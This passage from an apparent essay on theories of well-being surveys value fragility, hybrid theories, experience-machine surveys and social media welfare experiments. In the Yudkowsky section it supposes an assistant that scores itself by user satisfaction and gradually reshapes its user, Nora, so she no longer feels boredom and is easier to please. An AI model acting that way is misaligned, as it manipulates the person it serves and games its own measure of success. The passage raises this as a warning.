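Terlazzo doubts that this move succeeds. A woman whose parents taught her to think only of herself, and who wholeheartedly agrees with them, isn't really able to care for others, even if she has neighbours to care for. If so, having some of the capabilities requires valuing them, and a person who sees no value in one of these can't count as having freely declined it. The consequences are worst for people who grew up deprived. Suppose two women firmly believe that girls shouldn't go to school, and only one of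 them went. On this reading, the one who didn't go has an adaptive preference until she changes her mind, while the other may remain an authority on her own good. Nussbaum never says this outright. Terlazzo infers it from her remarks on deprivation and emotional barriers, so Nussbaum might be able to avoid it by defining capabilities less demandingly.

Terlazzo's objection is about what states may declare, and she allows individuals to think that their friends are wrong about what makes a life good. An AI that served millions of people would presumably be closer to a state than to a friend. But she also accepts that a state's other duties may sometimes outweigh this kind of respect, as with postwar Germany's duty to protect people targeted by neo-Nazis. Defenders of Nussbaum could make the same argument for a state that tells parents their daughters' education matters.

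Terlazzo proposes calling a preference adaptive when the person would be very unlikely to keep it after reflecting in better circumstances. Lists like Nussbaum's would then serve only as guides to what may be stopping people from working out what they want. In case C, this means building the school, giving the woman time to get used to it and then asking her again. If she still has no use for it, Terlazzo would accept her answer. But the test is a version of considered preference, an inside standard, and the woman in case E had already reflected in good circumstances when she chose her treatment.

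### One missing ingredient

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer whose essays shaped much early thinking about AI alignment, also condemns futures full of satisfied beings. His best-known statement of the view is a January 2009 blog post. *Value is Fragile* argues that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it are derived reliably and in detail from human values.

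Yudkowsky asks readers to imagine a mind that has almost all human values but lacks boredom. It finds one excellent experience and replays it forever. A second mind knows which feelings people enjoy, but not that the feelings should be about anything real, so it feels that it has made a discovery or helped a friend when it has done neither. A third, which he isn't sure is possible, values discovery but not experience, and makes real discoveries that nobody is there to enjoy. He thinks one omission ruins everything in each case, and grants that not every omission would do so, but thinks more than one could.

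Whether he is right depends on how the ingredients of a good future combine. Suppose there are ten of them, and an AI divides 100 units of effort among them in amounts $x_1, \dots, x_{10}$. If a future is only as good as its scarcest ingredient, its value is

$$V = \min(x_1, x_2, \dots, x_{10})$$

An AI that accounts for all ten ingredients gives each 10 units, so $V = 10$. An AI that accounts for only nine gives each of those about 11 units and the last one none, so $V = 0$. If the amounts were added instead, both futures would score 100, and the missing ingredient wouldn't matter. Yudkowsky's examples are persuasive because it is hard to believe that any amount of a single repeated pleasure makes up for lacking everything else. They are less persuasive about a future that has friendship, music and knowledge but no sport.

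An extra value does much less damage than a missing one, as the blog post *On the fragility of values* argues. Let $U$ be the correct measure of a good future and let $W$ be some mistaken addition that never contributes less than 0 or more than 1. If $x^*$ is the best future by $U$, and $x'$ is the one that an AI maximizing $U + W$ would choose, then $U(x') + W(x') \ge U(x^*) + W(x^*)$, and therefore

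$$U(x^*) - U(x') \le W(x') - W(x^*) \le 1$$

So the mistake loses at most one unit, which may be trivial. The danger is leaving something out when the values are first written down. One objection, in a reply to that post, is that the world can produce a lot of something nobody aims at. Nobody is trying to maximize carbon dioxide, for example, yet the modern world makes a lot of it. Some goods may arise that way too. But an AI pushing hard toward nine goals has no reason to leave room for the tenth if it gets in the way.

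This suggests that a short list of prohibitions won't secure a good future. The list can rule out a future in which machines murder or rob people, but it can't rule out one that consists of a single pleasant hour on repeat, because that future need not involve any crime. In *Complexity of value*, Yudkowsky claims that an AI whose preferences rest on a small amount of data won't act acceptably well if it gets no further information from people. A defender of the short list could reply that the AI doesn't need to know about boredom, because its users will ask for something else when they get bored.

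That reply works only while people's own wants direct their lives. An assistant that scores itself by its user's satisfaction, like Nora's, would score higher if it removed her boredom, because a person who never tires of anything is much easier to please. If it changed her gradually, without force or lies, it would break none of the prohibitions, at least as injury is usually understood. Afterwards she wouldn't ask for boredom back. Yudkowsky makes the same point about whole civilizations, arguing that once nobody holds a value, nobody will want to restore it.

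Yudkowsky's standard differs from the perfectionist's because he thinks that human values, boredom included, are products of a particular evolutionary history and exist only in human brains. So the complaint about the dull future comes from people now, and the contented people in it could ask why they should live by our wants. This is the conflict between earlier and later selves, but between generations. Yudkowsky would welcome a civilization whose pleasures he couldn't understand. He replies to those who would let the future go its own way that tolerance and the love of variety are human values too, so dropping human values would mean dropping these as well. That is a fair answer to them, but it gives the contented people no reason to think they are missing anything.

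### Goods that leave their owner cold

All these views face an older objection. If a woman has knowledge, friends and achievements but feels nothing about any of them, it is hard to see how they benefit her. Crisp's third woman, who writes the great novel from duty and enjoys none of it, is one example.

Yudkowsky shares the intuition behind the objection. In an earlier post, *Not For the Sake of Happiness (Alone)*, he recalls meeting the futurist Greg Stock, who predicted that pills would replace the joy of scientific discovery. Yudkowsky told him that he would never take them. When Stock said the pills would be far more fun than the real thing, Yudkowsky agreed that they might be, and said he would make sure to avoid them. Nozick gave similar reasons for refusing his machine. But Yudkowsky also sees no value in a screensaver making beautiful pictures in a locked room where nobody will see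 them. He concludes that full value seems to need "both the objective and subjective component", meaning a real discovery and somebody who takes joy in it.

Philosophers call this a hybrid theory. A life goes well to the extent that it contains real goods that the person wants or enjoys. Parfit considers a similar view at the end of *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, on which knowledge and love have no value without pleasure, and pleasure in the wrong things has none either. If enjoyment were just one of ten goods on a list, Crisp's third woman would still benefit from the other nine, but on a strict hybrid theory they do nothing for her.

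The endorsement requirement makes it harder to say what the woman in case C is missing. If she doesn't want schooling, a hybrid theorist can't say that it would be good for her, unless she would come to value it once she had it. In that case the theorist is relying on considered preference again. What she values may also reflect her poverty. The book chapter *Adaptive preferences* raises this worry about the idea that people reach a decent minimum when they achieve a project they value, since a lack of opportunity can shape what they value.

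Case E looks easier at first. The woman endorses her life, but her work and friendships have lapsed, so she has the subjective part of a good life but not the objective part. A hybrid theorist can therefore call her life poor without saying that her feelings are false or that she ought to want something else.

But suppose she takes the treatment and her friends keep her from drifting away by visiting every week. A former colleague brings her interesting work, which she does well. She is content with all this. If contentment counts as endorsement, she now has both halves, and her life may be better than before the treatment, when she sometimes quarrelled with her friends and worried about her work. Many people who dislike case E will find that hard to accept, because she would be just as content whatever happened, even if her friends stopped coming.

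The theorist could answer that endorsing a friendship means caring about that particular friendship, which includes being ready to mind losing it. That seems right about friendship. But then nothing can be good for her while the treatment lasts, because she can't mind losing anything. The theorist would have to say this about a healthy woman with interesting work, loyal friends, visitors and no complaints.

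## Do people want more than contentment? Experience-machine surveys

Anyone who finds something missing from that woman's life assumes that people care about more than how their lives feel. Nozick designed the experience machine to show this. He expected almost everybody to refuse it but never checked. Other philosophers readily agreed, and Dan Weijers, a philosopher in New Zealand, listed 28 authors who treated the refusal as refuting hedonism. Since 2010 several researchers have asked people whether they would use the machine, and the answers are less uniform than Nozick expected.

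### Three reasons to refuse

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick argued that people want to do certain things, not merely have the experience of doing them. The Rotman Institute of Philosophy quotes his claim that the wish to act also comes first. For example, a climber wants the feeling of reaching a summit only because she wants to reach one.

Nozick also argued that people want to be a certain sort of person. He called someone floating in a tank an "indeterminate blob" who can't be brave, kind or witty, and he described plugging in as a form of suicide. His last reason was that the machine confines people to a human-made world and cuts them off from any deeper reality.

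The claim about character is the easiest to doubt. In a student essay, *Is the Experience Machine Fatal to a Utilitarian Conception of Justice?*, Geist (2024) suggests that a person's qualities may show in her experiences as well as in the real world. If a woman in the machine jumps into a river she believes is real to save a drowning child, she seems brave even though nobody was in danger. The claim about doing things is harder to dismiss, because she hasn't saved anyone.

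People's refusal to plug into the experience machine refutes hedonism only if they refuse because they care about something besides how life feels, and the best explanation of their caring is that this thing really is good for them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that most people value wealth too, but that someone who doesn't isn't necessarily making a mistake. The surveys mainly test whether people refuse, and why.

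### Refusing the original offer

In August 2012 Weijers surveyed four first-year marketing and philosophy classes, giving each student one of seven versions of the experience machine scenario. *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (Weijers 2013) reports that 66 of the 79 students who read Nozick's 1974 version (84 percent) refused the machine. The philosophy and marketing students didn't differ significantly.

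Weijers also asked for reasons, and many answers ignored part of the scenario. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 34 percent of those who refused gave answers of this kind, such as that the machine might break down. Another 10 percent seemed to imagine something more sinister than Nozick had described, and a further 9 percent disliked a detail of the 1974 version, in which people come out every two years. Some of this sorting is debatable. Weijers attributed answers such as "scary or unnatural" to an overactive imagination, although the machine's artificiality was one of Nozick's own objections. But even if we exclude all these refusals, about 31 remain against 13 acceptances, a refusal rate of about 70 percent.

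Training in philosophy doesn't seem to prevent these mistakes. In a 2018 study by Löhr, 46 percent of the philosophers who chose reality had misimagined the case in one of these ways, compared with 39 percent of the laypeople. One philosopher said they could not ignore "my husband and son", though Nozick had asked readers to set such duties aside.

Weijers then rewrote the offer in stages to remove distractions. The two middle figures below are calculated from the differences between versions reported in his conference slides, Weijers (2018), *Experience Machine Experiments*.

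| Version | Who would enter the machine | Share choosing reality |
|---|---|---|
| Nozick's 1974 offer | The respondent | 84% |
| The offer with fewer irrelevant details | The respondent | about 68% |
| The same offer, made to someone else | A stranger, Boris | about 56% |
| Boris has already spent half his life in a machine | A stranger, Boris | about 45% |

In the last version, Boris learns that somebody has been switching him between a real life and a machine without his noticing. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine, and nearly all his least enjoyable ones in reality. He must now choose one permanently, and he won't remember choosing. Weijers asked what would be "the best thing for Boris to do for himself", ignoring the effects on family, friends and society, and 54.5 percent chose the machine. Weijers concluded that this version gives no strong evidence for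 or against theories on which only experiences matter.

In an earlier run in 2011, students read that people in the machine "still made autonomous decisions", and 60 percent (75 of 124) chose the machine for a stranger in Boris's position. For 2012 Weijers changed the text to say that it only felt as if they made decisions, and that they "didn't really do these things". Support for the machine fell by about six points, as Nozick would have expected, but the two runs used different groups of students and the drop could easily be chance.

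### People who are already inside

Weijers thinks most refusals come from status quo bias, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments* (Weijers 2013) collects evidence that this bias is common. In one experiment, students received either a mug or a chocolate bar for filling in a survey, and only about 10 percent swapped when they could do so for free. In another, two groups of electricity customers chose among six combinations of price and reliability. About 60 percent of each group preferred the combination they already had, and only 6 percent preferred the other group's.

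One way to look for the bias is to reverse the choice by asking people to imagine they are already in the machine. If they care about reality, they should want to leave. The philosopher Felipe De Brigard tried this with 72 undergraduates who had never studied philosophy. In his story, a stranger tells you that your brain has spent your whole life in an experience machine by mistake, and asks whether you'd like to come out.

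De Brigard gave 24 students each of three descriptions of their real lives. The Chronicle of Higher Education reported the results when his paper appeared in 2010:

- With no description of the real life, 54 percent wanted to leave the machine.
- If they were really prisoners in a maximum-security prison, 13 percent wanted to leave.
- If they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco, 50 percent wanted to leave.

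The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that 13 percent chose reality when the machine was the familiar option, but that figure comes only from the scenario in which real life was a prison. It shows that most people would rather live in an illusion than in prison, which few people doubted.

The Monaco result is more surprising, and it is De Brigard's best evidence for his conclusion that people value the life they have, whether or not it is real. These students could have had both reality and a life of luxury, yet half preferred to stay where they were. The first group's answers fit that conclusion less well. Leaving meant giving up their whole familiar life for one they had been told nothing about, and 13 of the 24 still wanted to go. If people cared only about keeping what they have, most of that group would have stayed. With groups this small, the true share behind a result of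 50 percent could be anywhere from about 30 to 70 percent, so the figures can't support a fine comparison between the two groups.

De Brigard has since restated his position more strongly in a book chapter, *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025). Its abstract gives risk aversion alongside status quo bias as a reason people decline the machine. This is a fair addition, since anyone who enters for life swaps a life she knows for one she doesn't. But leaving the machine for an undescribed life is also a risk, and half of his students in 2010 were ready to take it. The surveys support the claim that habit and caution inflate the refusals, but not the title's claim that reality doesn't matter.

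It is also hard to say when preferring what you already have is a bias. Weijers discusses a child's first pair of shoes, which have no resale value but bring back happy memories. He says it is irrational to prefer them to something that would give you more joy, other things being equal. But a mother might keep the shoes because her son wore them, and refuse a perfect replica that would please her more. Calling her irrational assumes the hedonist view that only joy could make the shoes worth keeping.

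### Losing one's friends

In 2011 the philosopher Basil Smith criticized De Brigard for using small samples and giving too little detail about how he ran his study. He also pointed out that people who leave De Brigard's machine lose everyone they have ever known, which may matter more to them than how familiar their life is. Smith therefore ran his own surveys with a more varied group of people from two countries. In one version he stressed that they would have to start life again in reality, and 71 percent chose to stay in the machine. In the most similar version of De Brigard's survey, which told students that their real life was nothing like the one they knew, 59 percent chose to stay.

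Smith also argued that no survey could settle the matter, because respondents can't put themselves in the position of someone who really has to choose. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that a calm respondent may judge better than a frightened one. That seems right for learning what people value on reflection, but it is less reassuring for predicting what they will do when a company offers them the machine.

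Weijers tested the point about relationships. In surveys he presented in 2018, he offered Americans recruited online a permanent place in a personal machine. Their experiences there would be vastly more enjoyable, and they would seem to meet improved versions of all their favourite people, but no one else would really be there. Of 140 respondents, 58 percent said refusing was the best thing to do for themselves. He told another 101 people that their families and friends had all entered machines of their own, and only 32 percent refused.

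Weijers reads this as a sign that reality isn't worth much without one's family, and he calls the results bad news for people who use the machine to argue against hedonism. But the 26-point drop also supports the opposite conclusion. The machine offered both groups the same experiences, including the company of people who seemed exactly like their friends. If only experiences matter, the location of the real friends should make no difference. It made a large difference to the answers, so many respondents apparently wanted their actual friends and not just the feeling of being with them. (Some may have been thinking of what they owed their families, although the question told them not to.) On this reading, the surveys cast doubt on the idea that people value reality in general and suggest that they value particular parts of it, other people most of all.

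### When both lives feel the same

Most of these offers make people choose between reality and extra pleasure, so choosing the machine doesn't show that someone is a hedonist. *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (Cosker-Rowland 2017) describes a view on which contact with reality is good for people, but great pleasure is worth more. Someone who holds this view would send Boris into the machine, and would also plug in a lonely man in constant pain. De Brigard found that many more people chose the machine over prison than over Monaco, as we'd expect if they cared about both pleasure and reality.

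Cosker-Rowland therefore rewrote the story of Boris so that both lives were equally long and happy, and told respondents the machine would never break down. Of 81 people recruited online, 73 said Boris should choose the real life. Seven of the other eight gave explanations showing that they had ticked the wrong box or believed the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

Critics have an objection that Weijers calls the freebie problem. Geist sets it out as a small calculation. Let $p$ be the probability, in a respondent's mind, that only experiences matter. Let $x$ be the value of the experiences, which is the same in both lives, and let $y$ be the value of living in reality if it does matter. The expected values are

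$$u(\text{machine}) = x, \qquad u(\text{reality}) = x + (1-p)\,y$$

If both lives are equally pleasant, reality is never the worse choice, because $(1-p)\,y$ can't be negative. Suppose a woman is 95 percent sure that hedonism is true ($p = 0.95$), values the pleasure in either life at $x = 100$, and thinks reality is worth an extra $y = 10$ if hedonism is false. She values the machine at 100 and reality at 100.5, so she gives the same answer as someone who thinks a life of illusion is worthless. When people give up no pleasure by choosing reality, their choice is weak evidence of how much they care about it.

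The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also considers it a serious mistake that the survey had no box for "equally good". But Cosker-Rowland asked people to explain their answers, and only one of the 73 wrote that it made no difference. Most said in some form that reality matters in itself. These explanations are better evidence than the boxes people ticked, because a hedonist who was only hedging would presumably have said so.

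The same calculation applies to the surveys in which choosing reality meant giving up pleasure. If the machine offers extra pleasure worth $b$, a person should choose reality only if $(1-p)\,y > b$. The woman who is 95 percent sure of hedonism would stay in reality if $b$ were 0.4, but not if it were 0.6. In Weijers's last version of the Boris story, the machine was vastly more enjoyable, and about 45 percent still chose reality for him. Each of those answers is stronger evidence against hedonism than any of Cosker-Rowland's 73. Weijers's nearly even split is therefore not neutral evidence. Roughly half the respondents chose as a hedonist would, but the rival view that ranks great pleasure above reality also predicts that choice. The other half gave up a great deal of pleasure on Boris's behalf, which a strict hedonist has to explain as a mistake.

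### Contentment without an illusion

Unlike the woman in the machine, the contented woman in case E has no illusions about the world around her. Hindriks and Douven (2018) come closer to this case in *Nozick's experience machine*. In their study, 71 percent of participants refused a short version of Nozick's machine, but only 47 percent refused a pill that gave pleasant experiences, and 89 percent were willing to take a pill that improved people's abilities.

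A pill is more familiar than a tank with electrodes, which may explain part of the change. But the pill also leaves people in touch with the world, so taking it did not necessarily mean giving up what the others had refused to lose. Respondents had to choose between feelings that fit their circumstances and simply feeling good, and they split almost evenly. A dislike of change alone does not easily explain why so many accepted the other pill. People seem to object less to altering themselves if they expect to be able to do more afterwards.

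In a 2021 study, Kelly Inglis described a future in which every sentient being is connected to a machine that gives a constant high, like heroin, with no virtual world. She asked students at a Chinese university whether this was a good future that we should want to achieve, and 5.3 percent said yes. Some of the others may have been picturing heroin addicts or boredom, which the story rules out. The question was also about the future as a whole, so a person could answer no without thinking that anybody in that world was badly off. It is still the most lopsided result in this literature, and it concerns the outcome that might be easiest for an AI built to maximize satisfaction to produce.

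### Whose values a refusal expresses

The surveys give good evidence that many people value something besides how their lives feel. The evidence is weaker on how much they value it, and on whether it is reality, friendship or achievement. People's views also aren't always settled. Weijers mentions that when he asks people whether an event can make their life go worse if they never experience any of its effects, they answer confidently, then often contradict themselves when he asks about an insult behind their backs.

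These surveys don't show what is good for anyone. Even if 84 percent refuse the machine, a hedonist will say they may all be mistaken. If the refusers are right, their choice still supports judging a life by the person's own wants as much as by a standard independent of them. Suppose a woman refuses because she wants real friends. Putting her in the machine would defeat that want, so a preference theorist can call it bad for her without any list of goods.

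The two standards give different results for the minority who accept the machine. In the surveys that asked people to choose for themselves, 16 percent of Weijers's students, 29 percent of Hindriks and Douven's respondents and 42 percent of Weijers's online group accepted. If they understand the offer and still want it, a preference theorist has to say that the machine is good for them. We can call their lives poor only by an outside standard, and most other people's refusal isn't enough to supply one.

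The Boris surveys look more promising for a defender of an outside standard, because respondents were judging someone else's good. But neither Weijers nor Cosker-Rowland said what Boris wanted. The 73 people who chose reality for him may have thought it would be better for him whatever he wanted, or assumed that he wanted what they did. A better test would specify that Boris has wanted the machine for years, knows all the facts and will never regret going in. That scenario is close to case A, which these surveys don't settle.

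The share of people who would accept the machine may also change. In his 2018 survey, Weijers found that people who were more interested in virtual reality, or who reported more depression, were more likely to accept it. He warned that he had tested many variables without correcting for multiple comparisons, so these links may be due to chance. But if virtual worlds become an ordinary part of life, most people may come to want the machine, and the two standards would then disagree about the majority instead of a minority.

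## Do people regret what holds their attention? Experiments on social media

People in the experience-machine surveys had to imagine a life that nobody has led. Social media allows a more realistic test, because researchers can study people who already use it and pay some of them to stop. If those people are glad they stopped, or wish the product didn't exist, they are finding fault with it based on what they themselves want.

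### Four weeks without Facebook

In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues asked 2,743 American Facebook users how much money they would want to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the November 2018 midterm elections. They then paid a random selection of those who asked for less than 102 dollars to deactivate, and checked that the accounts stayed closed.

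The quitters spent less time online and more time watching television alone and seeing friends and family. They knew less about the news, and their political views were less polarized. They also reported slightly higher well-being, by 0.09 standard deviations. At that size, a randomly chosen quitter would report higher well-being than a randomly chosen person who had kept Facebook about 53 times in 100, compared with 50 if quitting had no effect.

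The quitters kept using Facebook about a fifth less after the experiment ended. When the researchers asked again how much money they would want to stay away, they named a lower amount. Chicago Policy Review's *Are We Better Off with Less Social Media?* puts the drop at 14 percent, so someone who wanted 100 dollars before the experiment would have wanted about 86 after it.

The lower price people asked after a month away from Facebook suggests that some of them had overestimated how much they needed it. But 86 dollars is still a lot of money for not using a free website for four weeks. In an earlier version of the paper, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues conclude that even the lower prices imply a substantial benefit to users. A hedonist would say that quitting was good for these people because they felt better, but a preference theorist has to take into account that, after a month of feeling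 better, they still wanted a good deal of money, on average, to stay away.

### Limits that people set for themselves

If people overuse an app against their own wishes, they should welcome a way to limit their use. Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song tested this in their 2022 paper *Digital Addiction*. About 2,000 Americans installed an app that recorded their phone use, and some could also use it to set daily time limits. The limits were optional, and people who always stuck to their plans would have had no reason to set them. Yet in this group, use of social media and similar apps fell by about 16 percent.

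The same experiment paid some participants to use their phones less for three weeks. They continued to use them less after the payments stopped, which suggests that their use had been partly a habit. Participants also tended to underestimate how much they would use these apps in future. The two-selves model of the potato-chip party assumes that people foresee the temptation, but these participants foresaw only part of it. From these results, the researchers estimate that failures of self-control cause 31 percent of social media use.

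This is the best evidence for a complaint like the one many people make on behalf of the man in case D. He may be far from typical, but if his three hours were typical, about 56 minutes of them would come from failures of self-control. By the same estimate, people with perfect self-control would still do more than two-thirds of their current scrolling.

Later trials were much larger. In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (2025), Allcott, Gentzkow and many co-authors studied about 20,000 Facebook users and 15,600 Instagram users before the 2020 presidential election. Some of the co-authors worked at Meta, which owns both platforms. The researchers paid some users to stay away for six weeks and others for only the first week. The six-week group scored better on a combined measure of happiness, depression and anxiety, by 0.060 standard deviations for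 Facebook and 0.041 for Instagram. If one person were chosen at random from each group, the one from the six-week group would score better fewer than 52 times in 100.

Effects of this size are hard to reconcile with the idea that these platforms make the typical user miserable, though an average can hide serious harm to a few people. In a further exploratory analysis, women under 25 accounted for most of the Instagram effect. The experiments are also limited because each participant gave up the platform while nearly everyone she knew kept using it. She may have felt better for having her evenings free and worse for missing the conversation, and the average would show only the net effect.

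### Quitting alone and quitting together

To separate those two effects, researchers have to ask what a person would want if the others quit too. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues asked American college students this in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2024), which the *American Economic Review* published in December 2025.

They first asked 371 students who used TikTok how much they would need to be paid to deactivate their accounts for four weeks while everyone else at their university kept theirs. Each student chose between, say, deactivating for 80 dollars and keeping her account, and the offers then rose or fell until the researchers knew her price to within 20 dollars. A computer drew a payment at random. If a student was selected for the study and the payment was above her price, she would get the payment and deactivate. If it was below her price, she would keep her account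 and get nothing. This gives students a reason to be honest, because a student who exaggerates her price can't raise the payment and may miss one she would have been glad to take.

On average, TikTok users wanted 55 dollars to quit while others stayed, and 92 percent wanted some payment. The 235 Instagram users surveyed wanted an average of 47 dollars. Economists would normally treat these figures as a measure of the benefit the platforms bring their users.

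Next the researchers described a campus-wide deactivation, which they said they would carry out if they recruited more than two-thirds of the students at a university. In one version, they would ask the other participating students to quit in return for money, and each student could then decide for herself whether to quit. TikTok users wanted less money to deactivate under these conditions, $39, presumably because TikTok is less fun when your friends aren't on it. Instagram users wanted $37.

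In the last question, a student could shut down the accounts of all the participating students, including her own, or leave them open. The researchers would pay each of the others just enough to make up for the loss, so she didn't need to worry about making them worse off. If she preferred the shutdown without any payment for herself, the researchers offered her money to keep everybody's accounts open, and varied the amount to find the most she would turn down. If she went back to TikTok before the four weeks were over, the shutdown would end for everybody. Without that penalty, she could have turned down money for a shutdown and then gone back to TikTok anyway.

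Sixty percent of the TikTok users chose the shutdown, and users would have given up 24 dollars on average to get it. Among Instagram users, 46 percent chose it, and the average was 6 dollars. Students who didn't use TikTok would have given up 65 dollars on average to have the others' accounts closed.

### Why the two answers have opposite signs

It seems odd that someone would want 55 dollars to give up TikTok and would also pay 24 dollars to be rid of it. The explanation is that the two questions compare TikTok with different things. Let $u(x, X)$ be a student's benefit in dollars, where $x$ is 1 if she uses TikTok and 0 if she doesn't, and $X$ is the share of other students who use it. Set $u(0,0)$, her benefit when nobody uses it, to zero. The question about quitting alone measures

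$$u(1,X) - u(0,X) = 55$$

and the question about shutting it down for everybody measures

$$u(1,X) - u(0,0) = -24.$$

Since $u(0,0)$ is zero, $u(1,X)$ is –24, and the first equation then gives $u(0,X) = -24 - 55 = -79$. The average TikTok user is therefore 24 dollars worse off than she would be on a campus without it, and if she alone gave it up, she would be 79 dollars worse off than on that campus. The payment she wants for quitting alone includes compensation for being left out. Standard measures miss this because they assume that a product doesn't affect people who don't use it.

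The table treats the averages as if they belonged to one student and shows her benefit in dollars over four weeks. The remaining figure is the 39 dollars she would want if the others had also quit.

| | The other students use TikTok | The other students don't |
|---|---|---|
| She uses TikTok | –24 | 39 |
| She doesn't use TikTok | –79 | 0 |

Whatever the others do, she is better off using it. If all the students reason this way, they end up at –24, although they would all prefer the 0 they would get if nobody used it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Bursztyn and his co-authors call it a product market trap, in which people buy or use a product they would prefer did not exist. They point out that it may be hard to escape by agreement, since a student whose friends have all given up TikTok would be 39 dollars better off going back.

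The student in this example can know everything about TikTok, use it exactly as much as she planned to, and be right to use it given what the others do. Her trap therefore differs from the feed in case D, where the man's impulses defeat his plan. Her complaint still rests on her own wants, so a critic who repeats it on her behalf is not telling her what a good life is. Many of these students would also pay for a campus without TikTok, but no company sells one, which raises some difficulty for anyone who thinks, like Sugden, that markets are valuable because they supply what people will pay for.

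The researchers asked students who would prefer a world without their platform why they still used it. Of the Instagram users, 76 percent mentioned a fear of missing out, and one student wrote that without it "I will be completely out of the loop". TikTok users gave more varied answers, with 40 percent mentioning missing out, 33 percent addiction and 31 percent entertainment. The trap and the failure of self-control both seem to keep students on these platforms, and the importance of each seems to depend on the app.

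Other products may create similar traps. In a survey of 500 Americans, 44 percent of those who owned luxury brands said they would prefer a world without them, and 91 percent of iPhone owners wanted Apple to release a new model every other year instead of every year.

A company that profits from such a trap can gain customers by making life worse for people who don't use its product. Bursztyn and colleagues mention the green bubbles that mark messages from Android phones on an iPhone, which may sell iPhones by embarrassing people who don't have one. In the policy brief *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) recommend that governments restrict design features that punish people for staying away. They also discuss taxes on social media and tools that would help people quit together.

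### How firm the trap is

The TikTok result is strong, but the Instagram one is much weaker. Instagram users' valuations vary so widely that the average of –$6 has a standard error of about $7, so the true average could easily be zero or somewhat higher. The median Instagram user would need about $10 to accept a shutdown. It is safer to say that a large minority of Instagram users in the sample would have liked a month without it.

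The results also depend on which question users are asked. Although 60 percent of TikTok users chose to shut it down on campus for four weeks, only 33 percent said they would prefer to live in a world without it, so it is an overstatement to say that users wish TikTok didn't exist. For Instagram, 46 percent chose the shutdown and 57 percent preferred a world without it. Some people may want a month's break from an app they would be sorry to lose for good, while others may say they wish an app had never existed but not care enough to give up money for a shutdown.

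As a check, the researchers asked the same questions about map apps, which shouldn't make non-users feel excluded. Users wanted 49 dollars to give up their maps alone and 17 dollars for a shutdown. Map apps were a benefit by both measures, so the questions don't automatically produce a negative answer. But the amount still fell by 32 dollars between the two questions. The researchers suggest this may be because people dislike big technology companies, or feel some distaste for digital products or for other people being on their phones.

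These are real wants, but they are weak evidence about whether the app makes the respondent's own life go worse. If we treated the whole 32 dollars as a dislike of this sort and added it back, the average valuations would become positive, at about 8 dollars for TikTok and 26 for Instagram. That adjustment is probably too large, because it assumes that students dislike all three kinds of app equally. The fall for Instagram was 21 dollars larger than for maps, a difference that chance is unlikely to explain. Still, the calculation shows that we can be less sure of how large the trap is than of whether it exists.

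No student experienced the shutdown she had chosen, because the researchers never recruited two-thirds of the students at any university and so never carried one out. They concede that describing the plan as likely "may come close to the boundary of deception". Students in the Instagram and maps surveys estimated, on average, about a 45 percent chance that it would happen, and those who thought it more likely were no less negative about Instagram.

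The students were therefore predicting how they would feel, and they may have been wrong. When the researchers asked TikTok users who would prefer a world without the app how they would feel if they alone quit, 35 percent expected to feel left out, but 33 percent expected not to mind much and 17 percent expected some benefit. Bursztyn and colleagues acknowledge that the fear of missing out may partly be a misperception. The Facebook experiments give this some support, since people who quit alone ended up slightly happier. If the same were true of TikTok, some students would be spending time and attention to avoid a loss that would hardly bother them. That would be an ordinary mistake about their own feelings, which an inside standard can correct.

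### What Twitter's users asked for

A feed can also show people posts they don't want to see. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Smitha Milli and co-authors compared what Twitter showed people with what they wanted to see. They collected the tweets that Twitter's ranking had chosen for each participant, and those she would have seen in a feed of the latest tweets from accounts she followed. Then they asked her about individual tweets, including whether she wanted to see them.

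Overall, participants slightly preferred the tweets chosen by Twitter's engagement-based ranking to those in date order. But they didn't prefer the political tweets it chose, and said that these made them feel worse about the other political side. Of the political tweets that the ranking picked, 62 percent expressed anger, against 52 percent of those in date order. Participants were presumably clicking on tweets that they would rather not have been shown.

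Milli and her co-authors also tried ranking tweets by what users said they wanted. This reduced the anger and hostility, but it may also have shown users more tweets from their own political side. A critic might object that people ought to hear from those who disagree with them, but she can't appeal to the participants' stated wishes, since the ranking followed those wishes. Unless the participants would want more disagreement after thinking about it, she is applying a standard that isn't theirs.

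### What juries and states have condemned

American courts have started to hold social media companies responsible for how they design their products. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million to a young woman who said she had become addicted to their platforms as a child. A judge has refused to overturn the verdict (Law360, *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*), and both companies have appealed (ABC News, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, July 2026).

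Meta's defence bears on case D. Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict* describes Meta's argument that the woman was addicted to what other people had posted, not to the platforms themselves. Section 230, a federal law, protects platforms from liability for other people's posts. Plaintiffs in these cases usually blame features such as autoplay and infinite scroll, which keep showing new items whatever they contain. They argue that the companies did more than supply things that young people wanted to see.

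In August, Meta agreed to settle with nearly every state, in deals worth up to 18 billion dollars, and to change how Instagram and Facebook work for teenagers. About 5 billion of that depends on the states reaching similar settlements with Snap, TikTok and YouTube, according to CNA's *Snap settles with two teens during trial*. A second Los Angeles trial was due to hear two teenagers' claims that the platforms had caused their depression, anxiety and eating disorders. Snap, the maker of Snapchat, was the last company to settle, on 2 November, two days before opening statements, as The Straits Times' *Snap settles US social media trial days after Meta* (2026) reported. The trial therefore produced no verdict, and a settlement doesn't establish that a company did anything wrong.

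The verdict against Meta and YouTube is about injury to a child. Any short list of prohibitions includes injury, even if people disagree about whether a scrolling feed can cause it. Such a list also includes deception, the basis for the $25 billion penalty that a New Mexico judge imposed on Meta in October and that Meta says it will appeal. The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial* reports that the jury there had found that Meta misled Facebook users about the privacy of their data and its handling of hate speech. Neither verdict covers a healthy adult who spends his evenings on videos, is told no lies and feels fine.

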